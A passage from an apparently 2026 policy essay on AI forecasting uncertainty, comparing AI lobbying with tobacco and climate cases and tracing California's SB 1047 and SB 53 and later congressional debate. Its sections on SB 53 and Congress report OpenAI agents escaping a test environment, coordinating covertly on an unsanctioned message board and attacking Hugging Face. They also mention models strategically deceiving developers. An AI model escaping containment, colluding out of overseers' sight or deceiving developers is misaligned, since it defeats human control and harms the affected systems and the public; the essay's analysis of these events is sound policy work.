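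The climate range was also easier to plan around than the range of AI timelines. Emissions need to fall whether climate sensitivity is 1.5°C or 4.5°C, and the value mainly affects how fast and how far. Advanced AI might arrive in 2027 or in 2060, and the right policy can be entirely different in each case, which makes uncertainty a more serious obstacle for AI policy.

### When the alarm was false

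Tobacco and climate change are famous because the warnings were correct. Anyone who looks only at cases like these will conclude that sceptics are always wrong, so the comparison should also include cases where governments took precautions against a danger that didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and agreed with them on only four. About a third were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, either no government had regulated the activity or the critics had overlooked some other danger.

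The count of four false alarms out of 88 is probably too low. Hansen and Tickner required at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real, so a government could restrict something harmless for decades and the case would not count as long as scientists still disagreed. Their count also doesn't show how often precaution goes wrong, because that would require knowing how many precautions governments took in total. It does show that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when the evidence doesn't support them.

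One of the four was the US swine flu programme of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40–50 million people, and scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution".

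The epidemic never came. Doctors vaccinated about 40 million people, but by mid-December the government had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of those patients had died. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, on which it had spent more than $100 million, and later paid another $83 million in compensation.

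Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even with hindsight. A milder pandemic in 1968 had killed 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of a similar loss, spending $135 million would have made financial sense if the chance of an epidemic was above 3.5%, or above 7% if the vaccine could have prevented half. This calculation leaves out deaths from both the epidemic and the vaccine, but it illustrates why acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning turns out to be false.

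The more serious mistake may have been failing to consider a cheaper and more reversible option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was clearer evidence of an epidemic. A member of the advisory committee suggested this, but the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people started falling ill. They had a reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before a major outbreak. But the full committee never properly debated the idea. Officials also went ahead despite a small British study in which the virus caused only minor symptoms.

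A few members of Congress questioned the programme at the time. If one of them had argued that the evidence was too uncertain to justify drastic action, they would have been right, even though the argument would have sounded just like Singer's about the climate.

### Signs of the same tactics in AI

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI, which is hard to do with the subjects removed. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is Singer's sentence about the climate. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. They accepted that the risks of AI might justify precaution, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

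The comparison shows that people have made this argument before, including when it was wrong. It is much weaker evidence that people are making it dishonestly now, because sincere and paid sceptics would both talk this way. Casper and colleagues also chose the quotations for their similarity, and a sceptic of the swine flu programme could have supplied a fourth. They caution against drawing hasty conclusions from quotations out of context, and they describe the people calling for evidence-based AI policy as a diverse group. Nothing in the comparison suggests that Lofgren privately believed the risks were greater than she said.

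Funding is a better reason for concern. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Abdalla and Abdalla ask readers to imagine a leading health policy conference at which tobacco companies paid for many of the speakers and much of the event. Undisclosed ties are more troubling than open ones, and five of the authors who called for evidence-based AI policy in 2024 had undisclosed ties.

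But technology companies fund computer science for many reasons, and most of that research has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, whereas the tobacco committee existed to cast doubt on one finding. Publicly funded research can also neglect hazards. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the EU spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their potential hazards. A lack of evidence about a technology's risks can therefore reflect what funders find exciting, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

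The most systematic data on what AI companies tell regulators come from a November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues. They started with 13,698 public comments sent to 10 federal agencies, then discarded form letters from mass campaigns and comments under two pages long, which left 2,664 to analyse. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. When they checked the model against comments they had labelled by hand, it had found 81% to 90% of the references, depending on the type.

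A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources the other groups cited in comments of the same length, as a multiple of the business figure.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
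| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

\* Not significantly different from businesses.

Tran and colleagues think citing so little evidence "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The inconsistency is real, but their data can't show whether delay is the motive. They didn't record whether each comment supported or opposed regulation, or whether the companies that cited few sources were the same ones demanding more evidence. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited far more legal sources, so counting businesses alone understates how many sources the industry cites.

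The pattern is also unlike the tobacco industry's. Cigarette companies produced and promoted their own research, so a similar campaign over AI might lead businesses to cite more studies, especially their own. Earlier research on the food industry found that companies cited their own evidence more often than other commenters did. Tran and colleagues expected to find the same for AI, but didn't. In their data, 38 commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of those commenters were civil society groups, compared with 10 businesses. When businesses cited themselves, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. This difference deserves further study, but it is based on only 117 business citations.

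### Where AI is different

The most obvious difference between AI companies and tobacco companies is that AI companies' leaders say their product could be extremely dangerous. Kayser-Bril sees this as a new strategy for avoiding regulation. He says companies used to defend harmful products by demanding more evidence, and technology companies still do this with social media. In a 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to possible future catastrophes, which makes current harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the executives present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

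As evidence, Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them stopped building such models. Six months later, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warnings about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. He says she later pushed for a weaker AI Act.

This sequence of events fits both his theory and others. An executive might sincerely want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone, because competitors would carry on. Kayser-Bril has no equivalent of the tobacco memos, and he suggests that politicians and journalists may have found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Some of the warnings also come from people who gave up a stake in the industry, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023.

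His argument is still a useful reminder that people can exaggerate danger as well as doubt. The same questions apply to an executive who warns of extinction: what the company believes privately, who pays for the warnings, and what evidence would persuade it that the risk was small. But if he is right, AI companies are doing nearly the opposite of what the tobacco companies did, so someone who accepts his account can't also accuse them of simply denying the risk. A company could do some of both, though, by warning about AI in general while disputing the evidence for any particular law.

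Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and oil industries as case studies, but they say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans, and that it remains to be seen whether the companies will live up to them.

The evidence of harm also differs. By 1954 the American Cancer Society could report that smokers had a death rate 52% higher than non-smokers. Nobody can do a similar study of superintelligence, because nobody has been exposed to it yet, so Green's argument that governments should act on evidence from large groups doesn't help here. Climate change is a closer match, since Exxon's scientists predicted most of the harm before it happened. But they relied on well-understood physics and could check their models against measured temperatures. Second Thoughts points out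 that, unlike global warming, the risk from AI can't be measured objectively.

This difference matters less for harms that AI is already causing. The California report describes clear evidence of AI's role in fraud, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. A company that demanded ever more proof of those harms would be acting much as Green described. The evidence that AI could escape human control or help people make biological weapons is growing but incomplete, so asking for more of it is more reasonable.

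Experts also disagree about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with who employs them. Bommasani and colleagues note that some think the most serious risks are decades away while others expect harm to society as a whole within months, and that both groups are interpreting the same incomplete evidence. Some colleagues at the same research institute disagree over dates. People also change their minds, as Dean Ball did over California's AI bills, whereas the cigarette companies showed no willingness to be persuaded.

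Sincere disagreement can delay policy as much as a dishonest campaign can, and governments have less time to act on AI. They took about 40 years to act on the evidence about smoking. A four-year delay starting now, only a tenth as long, would last until the end of 2030, around the median date Kokotajlo gave earlier in 2026 for AI that matches top experts.

Leaded petrol may offer a better comparison than cigarettes. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators depended on whatever evidence it chose to give them. AI companies have similar control over evidence from their unreleased models and their records of what went wrong, such as Microsoft's on Bing Chat. A government that depends on a company for evidence could be slow to notice a danger even if everyone at the company were honest.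 It can reduce that dependence by giving independent researchers access to the models and records, without first having to prove that anyone is lying.

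## How governments have responded to uncertain AI forecasts

Governments have had to decide what to do about AI without knowing which forecasts are right. Some officials choose a date for the arrival of advanced AI and plan around it, while others wait for experts to agree. Some treat a prediction that hasn't come true yet as disproved. Several US states have instead adopted measures that make sense whenever advanced AI arrives. Politicians also have reasons for their positions that have nothing to do with forecasts. One way to tell how much the uncertainty matters to them is to ask whether their positions would change if everyone knew the date.

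### The case against SB 1047

California has the fullest record of this kind of argument. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon made with the help of AI. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener's office said these models would be substantially more powerful than any AI that existed at the time, according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

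Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on tests and guidance nobody had written yet. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She urged the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration".

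Casper and colleagues set a phrase from Lofgren's letter, "current evidence suggests otherwise", beside quotations about tobacco and the climate. The phrase is narrower in context, because Lofgren was discussing whether the dangers of open models justified the bill's precautions. She cited a federal review from the previous month that had recommended monitoring those models instead of restricting them.

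On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* reported their complaint that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was no basis in evidence for such a restrictive law "at this time".

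Those last three words suggest that better evidence might have changed their minds, but some objections in the letter didn't depend on evidence about AI risk. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo thought the bill would drive open-source developers to other states and entrench the largest companies. They also thought it might weaken the US lead over China, and that Congress should regulate the subject instead of California. They didn't mention when AGI might arrive, and a firm date wouldn't have resolved most of their doubts, which were about the potential harms and the proposed remedy.

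There is little sign of bad faith in this. Lofgren's committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections, and she and Eshoo welcomed its public reporting requirements. In effect, they accepted some of the process regulation and wanted to postpone the rest.

The technology industry wanted stronger evidence. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, to cause mass casualties. That was true, but any such example would itself be a catastrophe. The bill also concerned models more powerful than any that existed, so the safety record of existing models was only limited evidence either way.

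### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his message to the State Senate that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" (Newsom, 2024). But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis would study how AI's abilities and risks were developing.

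He also objected to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. This limit could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also applied the same strict standards to large models wherever people used them, whether for trivial tasks or critical decisions.

Wiener thought these criticisms contradicted each other. In a statement on the California State Senate website, he said Governor Newsom had faulted the bill for going too far and also for not going far enough, and had called the risks urgent while asking for caution. Wiener's first complaint is a little unfair, since a law can be too strict for some models and fail to cover others. His second is about a real problem, because Newsom didn't say what a trajectory analysis would have to show before he would sign a law.

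Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI bill in 2024, but he also announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on a "science-based trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This was better than simply shelving the bill, because the analysis would produce information that might change the decision.

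### What the experts found

The experts delivered the California report in June 2025, almost nine months after the veto. It contained no date for AGI. Bommasani and colleagues described AGI as "an uncertain variable" that could affect both the benefits and the costs of AI. They said experts disagreed over how to define it, whether and when anyone could build it, and how long it would then take to spread. Experts also disagreed, they said, over whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming years, with partial evidence for all three views.

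Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since their March 2025 draft, though their study did not settle how AI would develop. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In February Anthropic had reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Researchers had also seen more models strategically deceive their developers.

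Most of this evidence came from the companies' own tests. It did not include an observed catastrophe, but Bommasani and colleagues did not require one, and they considered the deceptive behaviour harmless so far.

The history of the internet has been used to argue for acting early. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other, and experts were warning about computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Governments dealt with such incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its weaknesses were hard to remove. This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma, since lawmakers in 1976 might not have known what to require.

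Bommasani and colleagues warned that the opportunity to set up effective AI governance might not last. They were uncertain whether the people most worried about extreme risks were right, but wrote that if so, the cost of inaction would be "extremely high". They did not endorse a particular bill, but recommended measures such as disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which would be useful whether AGI was two years away or thirty.

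### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement those recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the new law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost above $100 million, and some costly modified versions | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
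| Safety plan | Developers write, publish and follow one that meets a legal duty of reasonable care | Developers write, publish and follow one, but largely choose its standards |
| Dangerous models | No release or commercial use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down promptly | No requirement |
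| Outside checks | Annual independent audit from 2026 | Large developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if an incident demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; three of the four categories require actual harm |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million |
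| Oversight | A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047's maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That is ten times the maximum under SB 53, and the gap would be larger for more expensive models.

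SB 53 also lost some of its provisions in the legislature. In its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed changes made to satisfy opponents. Lawmakers removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. They also limited certain types of reportable incident to those that caused harm. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

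### Whether the delay bought better policy

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, six months after it took effect. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and code. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

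Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's wording helps explain the gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophe counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

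SB 1047 would have had a better chance of covering the break-in. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in didn't demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill's ban on using dangerous models probably wouldn't have applied, because it exempted reasonable evaluations and the agents were taking part in one.

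Supporters of the veto can reasonably say that the delay produced a law with broader support. Anthropic backed SB 53, and an earlier version passed the State Senate by 37 votes to none. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes laws that New York and Illinois have since passed, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 1047 might have faced years of litigation over what counted as an "unreasonable risk", at a time when nobody had reliable tests for it. Reliable testing has become harder since, so Lofgren's objection to that part of the bill still has merit.

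The delay was also short, and the veto affected the law's content more than its timing. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its first duties would probably have begun in January 2025, a year before SB 53's. But its audits and largest fines would not have started until January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 has weaker requirements than SB 1047, probably because a less demanding law needs less evidence to justify it and attracts less opposition. It is hard to attribute the change to better evidence, since the evidence of danger grew between the two bills. SB 53 also kept the faults that Newsom had found in SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold, exempts smaller developers from most duties, and takes no account of where people use a model.

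The delay produced a law that could pass, but probably not a better one. Postponing the ban on dangerous models was defensible, because a mistaken ban would have done serious harm and the tests were poor. That reasoning doesn't apply to incident reporting, where a false alarm only means some paperwork for a developer. Lawmakers weakened the reporting rule anyway, and it then missed the kind of event they would have learned most from. This judgement relies on hindsight about one incident, and nobody knows how well California would have enforced SB 1047.

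OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the break-in quickly changed its position. By late August, it was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. California could still act despite its narrow AI law, but the lawsuit came after the damage was done.

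Even a weak disclosure law gives outsiders something to check. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have violated California's SB 53 by releasing models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The allegation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. Much still depends on how California implements SB 53, which will also affect AI governance elsewhere (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

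### Treating a missed prediction as disproof

In August 2025, while California was finishing SB 53, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarised the post, which rejected the fear that one AI model would pull far ahead and give a single company overwhelming power. Sacks said that five American companies were competing closely and that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.

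That is evidence against the prediction that a single developer would already have an unbeatable lead. It is weaker evidence against one developer dominating the field later, and weaker still against other dangers. Five competing companies could each build a model that helps someone make a weapon, and cheap open models would make such help easier to get.

A missed date should change people's minds more if the forecaster had thought the event likely to happen by then. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views of AI, one implying a 10% chance of a runaway lead by August 2025 and the other a 1% chance. If August passes without one, their credence in the faster view should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because a runaway lead by then was unlikely under both views. If the faster view had implied a 90% chance, their credence in it should fall to about 9%. A critic who calls a forecast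 refuted therefore needs to show that the forecaster was confident it would come true by the date that passed.

Sacks qualified his claim, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He also wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed people to prompt them heavily and check their work. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack without authorisation. His post described AI in the summer of 2025 more accurately than it predicted the following summer, and any government that judges forecasts by what AI can do now runs the same risk.

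### Congress after the break-in

In September 2026, US federal politicians said less about forecasts than about power, speed and China. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, describes how politicians responded.

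Trump largely rejected the alarm about AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the country already had one. His argument does not depend on when advanced AI arrives.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed an emergency session to regulate AI because "we will lose the race to China". He told lawmakers not to panic and to handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies. If everybody learned that superintelligence would arrive in 2028, Johnson would probably worry more about losing to China, since the race would be closer to its end. His argument therefore depends little on uncertainty about dates. To answer him, supporters of a law would have to show that it wouldn't slow American companies much, that China would accept similar limits, or that the danger was worse than losing the race. A narrower forecast would help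 a little with the last of these and not with the others.

Johnson was open to learning more, since he wanted Congress to meet leading AI executives. But such meetings give Congress only the evidence that companies choose to share.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. He accused the administration of ignoring the warnings and said that if Trump didn't act, "Congress must." A briefing is useful under almost any forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and little is lost if the warnings turn out to be false.

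Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Neither proposal requires a date, but the ban would be easier to defend to someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away, because it would restrict little until then if lawmakers could define it well. A pause would restrict developers immediately, so the case for starting one now is much stronger if dangerous AI is close.

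Both parties were divided. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI, which Johnson opposed. Some Democrats preferred mandatory reporting or tougher safety reviews to Sanders's pause. One bipartisan House bill would have required developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. Lofgren criticised it in 2024, arguing that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off.

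None of the House proposals was close to becoming law in mid-September, when the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Responsibility for AI was also split among committees that rarely work together. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, likewise found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that progress could be slow. These obstacles would delay a law even if every member of Congress agreed on when advanced AI will arrive.

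Later federal policy weakened one of the arguments against SB 1047. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren said that the federal government should handle the issue and that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance". Two years later, the main federal safeguard for new models was a voluntary security review introduced in August 2026, and its terms remained unclear. Deferring to Congress had also meant relying on a forecast about politics.

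Amodei followed his essay with a proposal for legislation in November, which Sacks called "regulatory capture", according to Axios in December. That objection is about who benefits from regulation, so again it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override certain state AI laws for three years. This freeze would do little damage if states don't need those laws before it ends, or if Congress passes adequate rules. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI would match top experts before January 2029, and a three-year freeze starting in mid-2026 would last beyond that date. The act's supporters may have good reasons to want uniform national rules, but they would still need to explain why a three-year freeze is safe.

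### Local officials who didn't know and still wanted rules

An older survey suggests that not knowing how AI will develop doesn't always make politicians want to wait to regulate it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Over that year, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

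Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, and 52% did not. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers, and 22% said the same about the US economy. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues couldn't rule out causes other than ChatGPT for the change. They also didn't ask whether the government should regulate immediately or wait for better evidence, so officials who favoured delay could still have agreed that AI should be regulated eventually. And most of the officials thought they were unlikely to make AI policy in the next few years, so they could support regulation without expecting to act on it. Still, a majority favoured regulation even though many of them admitted that they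 didn't know what AI would do.

### Europe and the following year

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the European Union's budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said they now expected it in 2026.

That November, a group of scientists publicly asked her to retract the statement, objecting that it had no scientific basis and repeated the marketing of AI company leaders, who profit from such expectations. The objection is partly fair, because she gave a single year with no range, and "approach human reasoning" is so vague that people could argue over whether it had already happened. The complaint about profit is weaker, because Todd found that company leaders' short-term forecasts had been fairly accurate. Even so, a head of government or of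 the Commission who gives such a date should say where it comes from and how many experts disagree.

The date she abandoned, 2050, wasn't absurd either. A year later, it was the median answer of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, though for a different and more demanding milestone. Replacing one confident date with another 24 years earlier hides that informed people held both views at once.

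She argued that the EU needed a budget that could respond quickly because nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That argument didn't depend on either date. A forecast of 2026 to 2050 and beyond would have supported it better than the one she gave, and the scientists would have had much less to object to.

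## How people respond to dates, ranges and uncertain thresholds

An experiment on the American public suggests that the date given for advanced AI makes little difference to the policies people support, though politicians who give a single early date, as von der Leyen did, may hope it will make people take the subject more seriously. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on how policymakers respond to a range of AI forecasts. The closest evidence comes from research on climate change, official statistics and military decisions, and from laboratory games in which players try to avert a disaster.

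### A single date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, divided at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for the first group, 2030 for the second and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

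Earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing their jobs, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no change in the policies people wanted.

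Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), but they didn't test how credible each forecast seemed. The result may also be due to chance, since a significant effect in one group but not in the other two doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one did.

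The experiment tested how the public responds to single dates in forecasts about jobs. People who are unmoved by a forecast about their work might react differently to one about losing control of AI, and an official who has to schedule a law has more use for a date than a voter does. Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't show how years of news coverage would affect their responses. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, although Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, found that AI had still not become a strongly polarising issue.

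Even so, the result should discourage campaigners from picking the most alarming forecast. An early date seems to win them little support, and they will lose credibility if it passes without incident.

### A range with two ends

Experts often give a single figure because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

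The verbal warning reduced average trust in the figure from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. The range reduced it only to 4.31, a drop small enough to be chance. Across all four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the figure, but the verbal warning reduced it more than three times as much. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

In the third experiment, people who read a range trusted the figure less than people who read no range, but only when the range came without a central estimate. Calling a number "estimated" didn't make people think it was less certain. The fourth experiment used migration figures, a contested subject in Britain, and people's views on immigration didn't change how they responded to the uncertainty.

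Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a version on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those told the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

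*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, describes older, less reassuring studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

All the figures that van der Bles and colleagues used described the present or the past, such as the number of tigers in India, which could in principle be counted. Nobody can yet check when AGI will arrive. Most of their ranges were also far narrower than those for AI. Halving or doubling the unemployment range didn't change how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because most people don't know how precise unemployment figures usually are. Years are easier to grasp, so people might pay more attention to a forecast that spans half a century.

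Climate forecasts are a closer match. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, asked a representative sample of Americans to read predictions about sea level. Some people read only the most likely rise. Others also read the worst case, or both the best and the worst case. Adding both the best and the worst case made people trust the scientists more and accept their message more readily, whatever their education or political party, but adding only the worst case did not.

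*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the study, explains that this benefit disappeared when the scientists also acknowledged that storm surges could cause further, unpredictable damage. Stanford University (2019) reported the resulting advice that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with factors no one can quantify.

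AI forecasters can't follow that advice very far without misleading people. A forecaster who gives an 80% interval still sees a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it, and the upper end of Kokotajlo's interval was simply "after 2050". AI might also never reach the level in question. Experts are individually unsure and also disagree with each other, a combination that *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (Benjamin and Budescu, 2018) calls "hybrid" in sea-level projections. Forecasters who mention all this may lose some of the trust that a neat range would have earned. They should mention it anyway, because a government deciding whether to wait needs to know how much could fall outside the range.

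Howe and colleagues' worst-case result transfers more easily to AGI forecasts, because someone who warns only that AGI could arrive "as early as 2027" is giving just one end of the range.

### Officials and numbers

Vague words can be worse than an uncomfortable number because readers may misinterpret them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military planners privately put its chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, they wrote in a report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. The report's author had assumed readers would take "fair" to mean "not too good".

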